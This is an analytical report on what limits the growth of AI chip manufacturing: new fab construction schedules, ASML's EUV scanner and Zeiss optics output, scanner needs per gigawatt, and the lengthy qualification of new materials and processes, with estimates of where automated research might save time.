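In 2020 TSMC said its first Arizona fab would start production in 2024. In 2023 it postponed the date to 2025 because it could not find enough skilled workers to install the equipment. The fab started volume production in late 2024, about two years after the first tools arrived in December 2022. Wei says this stage usually takes a year.

TSMC announced its second Arizona fab in 2022 with production planned for 2026, then delayed production to 2028. At the start of 2026, after American customers pressed for more speed, it moved the date up to the second half of 2027, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026). That is still at least half a year later than first planned.

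The second fab also stood empty for a long time. Wei reported in April 2025 that construction was complete, according to ABC15's *TSMC finishes construction of second chip factory ahead of schedule*. But *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC planned to move in the tools only in the fourth quarter of 2026. Crews still had to install and test interior systems. Part of the wait was probably TSMC's choice. When an analyst asked about the timing of the Arizona investments, Wei answered that the schedule depends on the market. A year after the planned move-in is the fourth quarter of 2027, so the current target leaves almost no slack.

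TSMC began building its third Arizona fab in April 2025, and tools should arrive in September 2027. That is 29 months, longer than Exyte's American average for construction, even though TSMC has been building on the same site since 2021. TSMC broke ground on a fifth fab on December 4, 2026, but gave no production date, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

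Terafab has the boldest schedule, aiming for volume production by the third quarter of 2028. It is a joint venture of Elon Musk's SpaceX and Tesla, and Intel has also joined. Musk wants the chips it makes each year to use a terawatt of power in total. He called the schedule "very aggressive" and said it had "big error bars", according to Reuters' *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab Targets 2028 For Volume Chip Production, Says Musk* (2026).

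*Terafab Will Be 50 Times The Size Of Pentagon* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that construction in Texas was under way by August 2026. Musk had announced the plan by that April, so the public preparation was much shorter than Exyte's 14 months, although some work may have begun earlier in private. At the American pace, the building would be ready in August 2028 and production would start a year later. At the Taiwanese pace, the building would be ready in September 2027 and production would start in September 2028, the last month of Musk's target. Terafab can therefore meet that target only if crews in Texas build as fast as experienced crews in Taiwan and output then rises almost immediately.

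The first investment in Terafab is $16.8 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape*. Exyte estimates that a single leading-edge fab costs $20 billion or more, so anything that opens in 2028 will probably be a small part of the planned 100 million square feet. By December 2026, Terafab had only started construction.

One county away, TSMC has filed plans for a $22.6 billion fab that would start production in 2031. It plans to spend most of its $14 billion tool and equipment budget in 2030 (Downing, 2026, *TSMC's $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn't make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031*). The one-year gap between tools and production matches Wei's rule. The two Texas projects' target dates are almost three years apart, and the most likely reason is that the companies are willing to take different risks.

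Chipmakers are cautious about expanding because past booms ended with expensive fabs standing idle. *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing* (van Gerven, 2026) quotes Musk's complaint that TSMC, Samsung and Micron are comfortable expanding only at a rate "much less than we would like". The delay this caution causes counts as permission time. Automated research might shorten it by forecasting demand more reliably, but the company paying for the fab would still take a risk.

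### Finding space in existing fabs

Since a new fab takes years, a chipmaker that needs more output sooner has to use the cleanrooms it already has. In the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that TSMC would wind down Fab 2 and Fab 5, two old fabs that process smaller wafers, and use the space to support leading-edge production. TSMC is also converting 5-nanometre tools in Tainan to make 3-nanometre chips. Both steps suggest that cleanroom space in Taiwan is scarce, but they are one company's decisions and don't show how severe the shortage is. TSMC is building 13 leading-edge and packaging fabs in Taiwan over the next several years, and its finance chief said in July that he foresaw no bottlenecks in the expansion plans.

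Planning matters more in converting an old fab than in building a new one, because the foundations, shell and much of the piping already exist. Engineers have to decide which tools to move, in what order, and how to keep the rest of the fab running. Automated research could help with this planning, but the amount of old space available to convert limits the gain, and crews still have to reinstall and test every tool they move.

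For a new fab, no source separates design from permits or installation from testing, so the split below is approximate.

| Kind of time | What it covers in building a fab | Rough duration |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking time | Design of the building and its systems, scheduling, ordering | Part of the 6 months (Taiwan) to 14 months (United States) before construction, then more design work during construction |
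| Experiment time | Checks of air, temperature and humidity, and the first test wafers | At least 3 to 4 months for the first wafers to pass through the fab |
| Build time | Foundations, shell, cleanroom and utilities, then installing and connecting tools | 13 months (Taiwan) to 24 months (United States) for construction, plus most of the year from first tools to production |
| Permission time | Environmental and building permits, and decisions on when to invest and when to buy tools | 12 to 18 months for an air permit on some large American projects, mostly alongside design; investment decisions can add years |

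## What limits the number of lithography machines?

A finished cleanroom can't make leading-edge chips until its EUV scanners arrive, and these are the hardest tools to get. Only ASML makes them, and it delivers them more than a year after the order, according to TNW's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*. ASML sold 48 EUV machines in 2025, four more than in 2024, according to the *Financial performance* chapter of its 2025 annual report.

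Of the 48 machines, 44 were low-NA and four were the newer High-NA type. NA stands for numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and a wider cone prints finer patterns. By July 2026 Intel was using High-NA machines for some layers of a commercial processor, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026), but other chipmakers were still deciding when to adopt them. The supply of AI chips for the next few years therefore depends mainly on low-NA machines.

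### How an EUV scanner works

A lithography machine projects the mask's pattern onto the wafer at a quarter of its size. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, short enough for the finest patterns, but air and glass absorb it, so the machine has to steer it through a vacuum with mirrors instead of lenses. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, divides the machine into four main parts in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 podcast interview: the light source, the optics, the mask stage and the wafer stage. He puts the price of one machine at $300 million to $400 million.

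Cymer, a San Diego company owned by ASML, makes the light source. The source releases tiny droplets of molten tin and hits each one with three laser pulses. The first two spread the droplet into the right shape, and the third heats it until it gives off EUV light, which a curved mirror collects.

The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors that direct the light to the mask and then to the wafer. Every mirror is coated with many alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, each a few nanometres thick, and reflects at most about 70% of the light that reaches it. After ten reflections, less than 3% is left. Each spot on the wafer must be exposed until it has received enough light, so a stronger source makes the machine faster.

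The mask and the wafer each ride on a moving platform called a stage. ASML makes the mask stage in Connecticut and the wafer stage in Europe. During an exposure, the two stages move in opposite directions while a narrow strip of light sweeps across the pattern. The machine prints an area of 26 by 33 millimetres, shifts the wafer and prints the next area, dozens of times per wafer. Patel says that the stages accelerate at nine times the force of gravity, yet each layer has to land within about three nanometres of the one below.

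ASML assembles the machine near Eindhoven in the Netherlands, tests it, takes it apart and flies it to the customer in many planeloads. Engineers then rebuild it in the fab and repeat the tests. Patel says this takes many months.

### Why a mirror takes months

Zeiss has to shape each mirror to within a fraction of a nanometre, and no polishing machine can do that in one pass. Technicians remove some material, measure the surface, work out where it is still too high, and polish again. Each pass depends on the measurement before it, so the passes can't run in parallel.

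Zeiss measures High-NA mirrors, which weigh several hundred kilograms each, in a vacuum chamber that is 5 by 10 metres and contains over 100,000 parts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output* (2026). Low-NA mirrors weigh about a tenth as much, but EUV mirrors in general take months to make.

More floor space lets Zeiss work on more mirrors at once, but each mirror takes as long as before. To supply mirrors for 30% more machines a year, Zeiss needs 30% more mirrors in progress at all times, with enough polishing equipment, measuring chambers and trained staff to work on them. If a mirror takes six months, Zeiss also has to start the extra ones at least six months before ASML needs them.

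Floor space also takes years to add. In May 2022, Zeiss broke ground on an expansion of its main site at Oberkochen that will add about 25,000 square metres for production and related work. The first staff moved in four years later, in July 2026, to a building that Zeiss (2026) describes as offices. Further buildings will open one by one.

Automated research could predict more accurately what each polishing pass will do, which might reduce the number of passes needed. Zeiss doesn't publish the number of passes, so outsiders can't estimate the reduction.

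The optics matter so much because ASML's only supplier is Zeiss, which can build them only in the German towns of Oberkochen and Wetzlar. In its annual report, ASML says that Zeiss's capacity limits how many machines it can produce, and that without Zeiss it "would effectively cease to be able to conduct our business". To get more optics, ASML finances Zeiss's chip division. At the end of 2025 it had lent the division €1.91 billion and paid another €1.19 billion in advance.

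Zeiss denies that it will limit ASML's production. *Zeiss dismisses bottleneck concerns* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that a Zeiss executive told Bloomberg the company was building capacity at a second site and could expand further if needed. But suppliers have an incentive to reassure their customers, and van Gerven notes that Zeiss delayed EUV scanners in two earlier periods, when the technology first entered mass production and during the pandemic chip boom.

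A smaller shortage in 2026, of ASML's immersion scanners, came from a low forecast. These machines print less demanding layers with light of a longer wavelength. In 2025 ASML asked Zeiss to prepare for far fewer of them than customers turned out to want. Finance chief Roger Dassen told investors that output was therefore low in the first half of 2026 and that ASML could only make up for it in the second half, according to a call transcript, Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). A better forecast in 2025 would have prevented the shortage, but by early 2026 no analysis could have replaced optics that Zeiss hadn't started making months before.

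### How far can ASML expand?

At the start of 2026, ASML planned to deliver at least 60 low-NA EUV machines that year, according to MarketBeat's *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). By July, ASML (2026) had raised the figure to about 65, 48% more than in 2025. It also planned to add 30% in 2027 and was investigating another 30% for 2028, which would mean about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028.

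ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in July that the company could reach both numbers in its existing cleanrooms and that this capacity would meet demand (Benzinga, *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call*, 2026). Three months later he said that the supply planned for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand, and that ASML was looking for ways to add more than 30% in 2028 (Evertiq, *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028*, 2026). Some customers had asked about ordering for 2029 and 2030.

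Demand here means what customers say they will want. Chipmakers who fear a shortage have a reason to ask for more than they need, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. But by July, customers had already ordered nearly all the machines ASML can make in 2027.

ASML started building a second large campus in Eindhoven on September 8, 2026, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). If construction takes as long as it did at Oberkochen, the first building will open in 2030. Any increase in machine production before then has to come mostly from the space ASML already has and what its suppliers can deliver.

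### How ASML took six weeks out of the build

Much of the planned increase comes from building each machine faster. TNW reports that ASML needed about 22 weeks to take a machine from the start of cleanroom production to shipping, and that Dassen now aims for 15 to 16.

Unlike in a busy chip fab, a shorter cycle time raises output at ASML, because each scanner occupies one cleanroom cabin until it ships:

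machines per year = cabins × 52 / weeks per machine

Building 65 machines a year at 22 weeks each would take about 28 cabins. At 15.5 weeks, those cabins could produce about 92 machines a year, more than the 85 that ASML plans for 2027. Producing 110 would take about five more cabins. ASML doesn't publish its number of cabins, and it probably built some of the 2026 machines on the shorter cycle already, in which case it would need to add more than five. Still, the calculation supports Fouquet's statement that 110 machines fit into the existing buildings.

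The additional cabins come from research, where ASML has used them for prototypes and test machines. It is now looking for another place to put these so that it can use every cabin for production. This raises output but does not shorten the time needed to build each machine.

ASML has not said how the six or seven weeks divide up, but Dassen's main explanation was that it can run fewer tests and still maintain quality. Dropping tests saves experiment time, and automated research should be good at choosing which ones to drop, since ASML has test records from every machine it has built and can check which tests ever caught a fault that later ones would have missed. ASML says in its annual report that it already uses AI to find the best order for its production phases, but it gives no figure for the time saved.

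Skipping a test can also move work to the customer's fab. If a fault gets past the factory, engineers will find it when they rebuild the scanner there, and repairs will delay production. Customers had to accept this risk, and Dassen says they are open to it.

The cut of six and a half weeks is also less than an eighth of the time customers wait for a machine, which is more than a year. ASML can't repeat these savings for long either. It can move its research machines out only once, and it will eventually run out of unnecessary tests to drop. Past investments in parts with long delivery times have also helped, Dassen told investors, but ASML and its suppliers will use up that reserve at some point.

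### How many machines does a gigawatt of AI chips need?

Data-centre companies measure new capacity in gigawatts of electrical power. Patel's estimate converts scanners into gigawatts, using Nvidia's Rubin generation of AI chips as an example.

Patel calculates that a gigawatt of Rubin chips takes about 55,000 wafers of 3-nanometre logic, 6,000 wafers of 5-nanometre logic and 170,000 wafers of memory. Each 3-nanometre wafer goes through an EUV scanner about 20 times, so those wafers need 1.1 million exposures. Including the other wafers brings the total to roughly two million.

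Patel then assumes that a scanner handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, which gives about 591,000 exposures a year. Two million exposures therefore keep 3.4 machines busy for a year, which Patel rounds to 3.5. Those machines cost about $1.2 billion, compared with about $50 billion for the full gigawatt of data centre capacity.

Patel counts 250 to 300 lithography machines that chipmakers already own. Adding 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and more each year, up to about 100 in 2030, brings the total to about 700. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt, they could supply 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year.

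The arithmetic is correct, but several of the inputs are uncertain, most importantly the speed of 75 wafers an hour. *Industrialization of EUVL and Future Roadmap*, an ASML presentation by Maas, gives rated speeds of 160 wafers an hour for the company's 3600D model and 220 for its successor, the 3800E. Fabs don't reach rated speeds because they often use more light per wafer than the rating assumes and lose time on set-up and on test wafers. Patel's figure of 75 is about half the 3600D's rated speed, which is plausible for the machines that fabs had installed by early 2026.

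By 2030, however, most of the installed machines will be newer. MarketBeat's *ASML Q4 2025 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* reports that ASML's 3800 has reached 220 to 230 wafers an hour. If fabs again achieve about half the rated speed, the average in 2030 would be closer to 100 wafers an hour. Patel acknowledges leaving out such improvements to keep the calculation simple.

Changes in memory production, however, raise the number of EUV exposures needed per gigawatt. Subtracting the logic wafers' exposures from Patel's total leaves about five per memory wafer. Memory makers are replacing several exposures on older scanners with a single EUV exposure, and their newest processes use more EUV layers. At eight exposures per memory wafer, a gigawatt would need about 2.5 million exposures.

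The table shows how these changes affect Patel's result. Patel calculated the 200 gigawatts as if AI chips got every exposure, but doesn't expect that to happen, so in the last row half of all scanner time goes to phones, computers and other products.

| Assumptions | Machines per gigawatt | Gigawatts a year from 700 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Patel's figures, unrounded | 3.4 | 207 |
| 100 wafers an hour | 2.5 | 276 |
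| Eight exposures per memory wafer | 4.2 | 165 |
| Both changes | 3.2 | 220 |
| Patel's figures, half of scanner time for AI | 3.4 | 103 |

The two technical corrections nearly cancel out, so Patel's 200 gigawatts is a reasonable estimate of the upper limit. The amount of scanner time that goes to AI matters more than either correction. In 2025, chipmakers could still shift plenty of scanner time from other products to AI, but Patel thinks little is left to shift, because Nvidia has become TSMC's largest customer.

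Each chip generation also does more calculation per watt, so 200 gigawatts of chips in 2030 would provide far more compute than 200 gigawatts of Rubin chips. Later generations may need more or fewer wafers per gigawatt, and nobody can know that ratio for chips that don't exist yet.

### How good are the forecasts?

Patel expected ASML to be making a little over 100 machines a year by the end of the decade, even if its suppliers expanded very aggressively. Four months later, ASML was looking into making 110 in 2028, two years ahead of that forecast. In the meantime it had received more orders and found tests it could drop and cabins it could free up, though the machines themselves were no easier to build.

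The difference has only a small effect on the total number of machines in 2030. If ASML ships 65, 85 and 110 machines in 2026, 2027 and 2028 and then stays at 110 a year, it will add 480 by the end of 2030, compared with about 430 on Patel's path. The additional 50 machines are 7% of Patel's total of 700, enough for about 14 more gigawatts. Because machines that already exist make up so much of the 2030 total, production would have to rise much further, and soon, to change it substantially.

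An earlier forecast, by contrast, was too high. ASML (2022) told investors that it planned capacity for 90 low-NA EUV machines and 600 machines of the older kinds a year by 2025 or 2026. In 2025 it sold 44 low-NA EUV machines and 279 of the older kinds. The 65 low-NA machines of 2026 are still more than a quarter below the planned 90.

ASML may have been able to build more machines than customers ordered. SemiAnalysis' *ASML & The Semiconductor Market In 2025 & 2030*, written just after the 2022 announcement, doubted both that ASML could ship so many machines and that enough demand existed. Weak demand probably explains much of the shortfall. ASML's annual report describes demand outside AI as subdued in early 2025, and the cut in Zeiss's immersion optics that year is consistent with that.

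Patel blames the slow expansion of the whole supply chain on the same caution that holds chipmakers back. Few suppliers believe the market will reach 200 gigawatts a year, so each company plans for a little less than its customers want. Patel sells research on this industry and has argued for years that the industry's forecasts are too low, but ASML's revisions during 2026 support his argument. At least some of the delay in scanner supply is therefore permission time.

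### More wafers from the machines already installed

Chipmakers can also get more out of the scanners they have. Making a fleet of 300 machines 10% faster is equivalent to adding 30 machines, almost half of ASML's planned output for 2026. Software improvements need no new mirrors or extra cleanroom space.

Customers are buying such upgrades eagerly. ASML's income from service and upgrades reached €3.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and the company expects it to grow by over 30% that year. ASML (2026) says much of the upgrade business is software, which takes little machine time to install and raises output immediately. Fouquet told investors that ASML offers upgrades for every version of its low-NA EUV scanners and plans new ones for 2027 and 2028.

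Automated research could add lithography capacity most directly by improving the software that controls a scanner's stages and the predictions of how its optics warp as they heat up, because this work is mostly thinking. Engineers still have to test the results on a real scanner, and test machines could become harder to get as ASML tries to free cleanroom cabins for production.

Software can't make an old scanner as fast as a new one. Maas lists upgrade packages that take ASML's older models, rated at 112 and 135 wafers an hour, to between 137 and 160. The newest models reach 220 or more because they also have better hardware. ASML expects 30% more machines to provide about 45% more wafer capacity in 2027, because it will have stopped building the slower 3600D.

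A stronger light source shortens only the time a machine spends exposing each wafer. Patel expects source power to rise from 500 watts to 1,000. At 75 wafers an hour, a wafer takes 48 seconds. If the light is on for 30 of those seconds and the machine spends the other 18 moving and aligning the wafer, doubling the power cuts the exposure to 15 seconds and the total to 33, so the machine handles 109 wafers an hour. By Amdahl's law, even unlimited power would allow only 200 an hour unless the stages that move the wafer also became faster.

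A more sensitive resist (the light-sensitive coating on the wafer) could have the same effect as a stronger light source, because it needs less light. SemiAnalysis expected new resists, such as those containing metal oxides, to provide part of ASML's productivity gains.

Using less light makes defects more likely, however. An EUV photon carries about 14 times as much energy as a photon from an immersion scanner, so the same dose contains far fewer photons. At a typical dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre, about 2,000 photons fall on a square 10 nanometres wide. They arrive at random, so the number varies by about 45, or 2.2%, from one square to the next. At half the dose, 1,000 photons arrive and the variation rises to 3.2%. The real variation is larger because the resist absorbs only some of the photons. Too much variation causes rough edges, broken lines or missing holes, and each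 defect can ruin a chip.

AI systems can search for resists that handle this trade-off better, but chemists have to make each candidate and expose it on one of the scarce scanners that a better resist is meant to free up time on. A fab then has to qualify the resist before using it on products.

Chip designers and process engineers can also reduce the number of exposures. If they removed two of the 20 EUV exposures from each 3-nanometre wafer, a gigawatt would need 110,000 (5.5%) fewer exposures. But Fouquet expects both logic and memory to use more low-NA exposures per wafer over time, including several for a single layer. Once chipmakers approve high-NA machines for production, the machines could pattern some of those layers with one exposure each.

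These upgrades shorten a chipmaker's wait for more capacity, but they don't change how long a new scanner takes. The table covers a new low-NA machine, and most of its entries are rough because ASML and Zeiss publish few durations.

| Kind of time | What it covers for a new EUV scanner | Rough duration |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking time | Choosing which tests to run, scheduling production, forecasting orders | Mostly overlaps with production |
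| Experiment time | Tests in ASML's factory and again in the customer's fab | Part of the 15 to 16 weeks at ASML, and part of the many months for shipping and installation |
| Build time | Polishing and measuring mirrors, making the other parts, assembly, shipping, rebuilding | Months for the mirrors, then the rest of the weeks at ASML and the months after shipping |
| Permission time | Customers' decisions to order, and decisions by ASML and Zeiss to expand | No fixed length; a decision delayed by a year can delay new capacity by as much |

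## Why must new materials and processes be tested for so long?

Once a new scanner is running, the fab still has to qualify it, as it does every new chemical and metal. In 2019 a problem with photoresist at one TSMC fab cost the company $550 million, according to SemiAnalysis. A small change in one of a wafer's many operations can cause a defect that engineers find only months later, when they test the finished chips. Other defects take years of use to appear. To qualify a change, the fab therefore has to show that it doesn't lower the yield and that the chips will last.

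### From the laboratory to the fab

The most detailed public timeline for a new material is in the Semiconductor PFAS Consortium's *PFAS-Containing Photo-Acid Generators Used in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2023). The consortium, which includes TSMC, Intel and ASML, warns against broad limits on PFAS, a family of long-lasting fluorinated chemicals. It has a reason to make replacing them look slow, so its time estimates are probably somewhat high.

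Most resists contain a photo-acid generator, which releases an acid where light hits it. When the fab bakes the wafer, each acid molecule sets off hundreds or thousands of reactions that change how easily the resist dissolves. Chemists want a generator that dissolves well in the resist, absorbs the right amount of light and releases a strong acid that doesn't drift far, but improving one property often makes another worse. Many resists blend three or four generators, and chemists find the right blend by changing it and printing test patterns.

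Resists of this type reached production about 20 years after the first publications. For a generator without PFAS, the consortium expects three to four years of invention, three to eight years of work on resist recipes and about ten years for chipmakers to fit the new resists into their processes.

A supplier must also make the material in volume and keep every batch alike. O'Neill, of the materials company Entegris, says suppliers must solve problems such as purity, particles and consistency before a new material can qualify. Suppliers can be hard to find, because chipmakers use such small amounts of these chemicals that a chemical company may see little reason to invest. Lam Research, which makes a resist that its machines deposit as a dry film, arranged for two companies to supply the ingredients, according to *Partnership Streamlines EUV Dry Resist Tech Chemical Supply Chain*.

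The chipmaker's own tests begin with short loops, in which engineers run wafers through only the few operations that matter, such as coating, printing, etching and measuring. A short loop takes days instead of months, but it can't show how the change affects a finished chip. For that, the fab has to use the material on real product wafers. The Semiconductor PFAS Consortium gives these times for one resist:

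| Stage at the chipmaker | What engineers do | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Patterning trials | Adjust the recipe and the masks until the resist prints the right shapes | 2 to 5 months |
| Process tests | Check defects, thickness and the effect on neighbouring steps, and make first test products | 1 to 3 months |
| Pilot | Use the resist on a small share of production wafers and compare yield and reliability | 2 to 6 months |
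| Changeover | Document the new process and replace the old stock | 2 to 3 months |
| Total if everything passes the first time | | 7 to 17 months |

New masks can add one to four months, and unexplained differences in the pilot can add three or four more. With both delays, testing a resist takes 11 to 25 months. Automated research could save most of these four to eight extra months by predicting which recipes will fail. It would save much less time on the pilot itself, because a leading-edge wafer spends three to four months in the fab. A two-month pilot is possible only for a simpler chip or for a layer near the end of the process.

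Fabs also can't test many materials at once, because if the yield drops after three changes, engineers can't tell which one caused it. The consortium estimates that a chipmaker would need six to more than 12 years to qualify 26 new resists. Testing them one at a time, at 7 to 17 months each, would take 15 to 37 years, so the estimate implies that about three are in testing at any moment. Better statistical methods could raise that number. In a factorial experiment, engineers give different wafers different combinations of the changes and then calculate the effect of each change. Automated research could plan such experiments well, though every extra combination needs wafers and time on busy machines.

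Other materials follow a similar route. Atomic layer deposition, for example, builds a film by exposing the wafer to two chemicals in turn, and each reaction stops by itself once it has covered the surface. According to *LLM Agents for Knowledge Discovery in Atomic Layer Processing* (2025), finding and verifying new chemicals for this process is slow and expensive. A new wiring metal also has to pass tests for electromigration, in which the current slowly pushes metal atoms along a wire until the wire breaks.

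### How to age a chip nine years in six weeks

Nobody can wait years to find out whether a chip lasts years, so engineers speed up its ageing with heat and voltage. Many kinds of wear happen when atoms or electrical charges jump over an energy barrier, and heat makes such jumps more frequent. The Arrhenius equation gives the acceleration factor, which is how many times faster the chip ages in the test than in use:

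AF = exp[(Ea/k)(1/T_use − 1/T_stress)]

Ea is the activation energy, the height of the barrier in electronvolts (eV). T_use and T_stress are the temperatures in kelvin during use and during the test, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 0.00008617 eV per kelvin.

In the standard example, Ea is 0.7 eV and the chip runs at 55 °C (328 K) in use and 125 °C (398 K) in the test. Ea/k is about 8,120, 1/328 − 1/398 is about 0.000536, and their product is about 4.36. The exponential of 4.36 is about 78, so a test of 1,000 hours, or six weeks, is equivalent to about 78,000 hours of use, or about nine years.

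*Stress-Test-Driven Qualification of Integrated Circuits* (2018), from the chip industry's standards organisation, JEDEC, requires 77 chips from each of three production batches to run at 125 °C or more for 1,000 hours. None of the 231 chips may fail. Qualcomm's *Part reliability* lists the same test for one of its products. JEDEC replaced the 2018 edition in 2022.

If 1% of all chips were faulty, the chance that 231 of them would all pass is 0.99 to the power of 231, or about 10%. If all 231 pass, the manufacturer can therefore be 90% confident that no more than 1% of chips would fail in this way. That is a weak guarantee for a company buying 100,000 AI chips, which is one reason manufacturers also run other tests.

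The result also depends heavily on the activation energy. JEDEC notes that at 0.4 eV, the acceleration factor falls to about 12, so 1,000 hours of testing represent only 1.4 years of use. Covering nine years of use would then take about 6,500 hours, or nine months.

The chip's operating temperature matters just as much. If an AI processor runs at 85 °C, the factor at 0.7 eV is about 10, so the standard test covers little more than a year of use. Covering five years would take about six months. Engineers also raise the voltage to shorten such tests, and they test wear-out separately on simple transistors and wires.

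### Why not test at 200 °C?

By the same equation, a test at 150 °C would take about 300 hours, and one at 200 °C about 40. But higher temperatures speed up some kinds of damage much more than others, because the acceleration depends on each kind's activation energy.

A test that is too hot can make a good chip fail. For example, a chip might have a weakness with an activation energy of 1.5 eV that would cause a failure after 20,000 years at 55 °C, so no user would notice it. At 125 °C, the failure would take almost two years, far longer than a 1,000-hour test. At 200 °C, it would take about 15 hours, so the chip would fail a 40-hour test.

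Very hot tests can also hide a weakness. JEDEC warns that temperatures above 180 °C can suppress stress migration, in which mechanical tension slowly moves metal atoms until a gap opens in a wire. It also warns that very high temperatures can create holes where two metals meet, because one metal spreads into the other faster than the reverse. JEDEC therefore advises against using a test as written if it causes failures that would not occur in normal use.

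Raising the voltage causes a similar problem. *Adaptive Sequential Test Planning for Multi-Mechanism Reliability Qualification* (2026) deals with three kinds of wear that progress at similar speeds in accelerated tests: electromigration, the breakdown of thin insulating layers, and a gradual shift in the voltage that switches a transistor on. A harsher test shows sooner how fast one of them progresses, but another may destroy the chip first.

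### What can software save?

The paper on adaptive planning proposes that software choose each stress level based on the latest measurements, whereas conventional plans fix the levels in advance. The software tracks the shift in switching voltage, which engineers can measure long before a transistor fails. This might shorten wear-out tests considerably, but the method has run only on simulated chips.

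Machine learning can also speed up some of the calculations around a test. Commercial tools for predicting how a large circuit ages are slow, and *SMART* (2026) uses machine learning to make these predictions faster. An earlier model it describes predicted how random ageing affects transistors with up to 98% accuracy, in much less computing time. These models learn from measurements or other simulations, so they work best for materials that engineers already understand. For a new wiring metal, engineers first have to measure the activation energy, which takes tests at several temperatures.

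Testing more chips can shorten tests for only some kinds of failure. Faulty chips tend to fail early, so manufacturers look for them in tests of 48 to 168 hours. To show with 60% confidence that no more than 100 chips in a million fail early, JEDEC requires testing 9,163 chips with no failures, or 20,223 with one. But if a wire takes 800 hours to wear out, engineers must run the test for 800 hours, however many copies they use.

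Under current rules, most new chips don't need the full test programme. A new design on a process that the manufacturer has already qualified may need only one batch of chips instead of three, and its maker doesn't have to repeat the wear-out tests. For a single expensive component, JEDEC allows a third of the usual sample. A new AI chip on an existing process therefore avoids much of the delay, which mainly affects new processes and materials.

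Making the test chips often takes longer than stress-testing them. JEDEC requires test chips from the production line, which spend about 13 weeks in the fab. If packaging them takes another two weeks and the stress test takes six, the whole round takes 21 weeks, and halving the stress test would save only three.

### Has AI shortened more than the search?

AI systems are already speeding up the search for new materials. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses an experiment, machines carry it out, and the software uses the result to choose the next. According to *Autonomous Experimentation and Self-Driving Labs for Materials Synthesis Using Deposition Techniques* (Maruyama, Takeuchi and Hattrick-Simpers, 2025), such laboratories promise to speed up this research by orders of magnitude.

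Students at the UChicago Pritzker School of Molecular Engineering spent less than $100,000 to build a small system that deposits thin films. It reached the properties they asked for in 2.3 attempts on average, and it explored the full range of conditions in a few dozen runs, work that would normally take a team weeks.

Semiconductors have been harder for self-driving labs. Drawing on six years of building such labs at MIT, Buonassisi (2025) described these materials in *Self-Driving Labs for Semiconductors* as a challenge for current technology. The laboratory in *Interpretable self-driving sputter epitaxy* (2026) grows 55-nanometre-thick films of the semiconductor gallium oxide. Software chooses the settings and a robot arm moves each sample in and out of the growth chamber, but a person still carries it to the measuring instrument.

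The project closest to a commercial chip material comes from China. In May 2026 the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and its partners announced that an AI-run platform could reliably produce a resin for photoresists (Dou, 2026, *Shanghai AI Lab, Partners Develop Key Chipmaking Material*). The platform plans experiments, controls several reactors and adjusts the next round. TrendForce's *Joint Team Led by Shanghai AI Lab Cracks Stable Production Challenge* (2026) reports that batches have become much more consistent, which is one of the things customers check. Neither report gives a figure for the time saved. The resin is for an older type of lithography that uses 248-nanometre light, and customers have not yet tested it.

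None of these projects has shown that AI can shorten qualification. A diagram in *What's Missing?* (Gottscho, 2024), a set of Lam Research slides, shows why. Selecting, making and measuring a material form one loop. After that, the manufacturer still has to scale up production, build the material into a device, test it and possibly start again. Even a US programme with up to about $100 million in funding for AI-designed chip materials aimed only to have them ready for industry testing within five years, according to NIST, the government agency that runs it.

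The midpoints of the consortium's ranges for a new class of resists are 3.5 years for invention, 5.5 years for work on recipes and 10 years at the chipmakers, or 19 years in total. If AI made the first two stages ten times faster, the total would fall to roughly 11 years, making the whole process about 1.7 times faster.

The gain is larger for a single new recipe. If a recipe takes three years to develop and one year to qualify, making development ten times faster would cut the total by about two-thirds, from 48 months to about 16, and qualification would then take up most of the time. The tenfold speed-up is an assumption, but even the smaller gain would be valuable because it would bring a new class of resists into use about eight years earlier.

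Suppliers can also progress faster than the industry estimates. In 2023 the consortium wrote that most resists had no PFAS-free replacement. DuPont has since launched its first commercial resist with a fluorine-free acid generator, according to I-Connect007's *DuPont to Discuss Development of EUV Photoresists*. This resist too is for 248-nanometre light, where the consortium expected PFAS to be easier to replace.

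### High-NA EUV: 27 months from installation to products

Qualifying a new machine follows a similar pattern, and Intel's High-NA scanner is a recent example. Intel originally planned to use High-NA for its 18A process, but later said that 18A was developing so fast that the machines wouldn't be ready in time, according to Alcorn's *Intel hedges its bet for High-NA EUV with the 14A process node*. Intel designed 18A for low-NA scanners instead.

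| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2024 | Intel finishes installing its first High-NA scanner in Oregon and starts calibrating it |
| October 2025 | Customers have run more than 300,000 wafers on High-NA machines |
| Late 2025 | Intel accepts a faster model meant for production |
| February 2026 | The total reaches 500,000 wafers, and the machines are available about 80% of the time |
| July 2026 | Intel ships notebook processors with some layers printed by High-NA |
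| September 2026 | Intel and ASML report more than a million wafers, including tests, research and products |
| 2028 | Intel plans volume production of 14A, its first process designed for High-NA |

The installation and acceptance dates come from More Than Moore's *Intel Starts Shipping High-NA EUV Silicon* (2026). The wafer counts come from ASML, Reuters' *ASML says next-gen EUV tools ready to mass-produce chips* (2026) and ASML (2026). The 14A date comes from van Gerven's *Intel confirms high-NA EUV deployment for 14A node* (2025).

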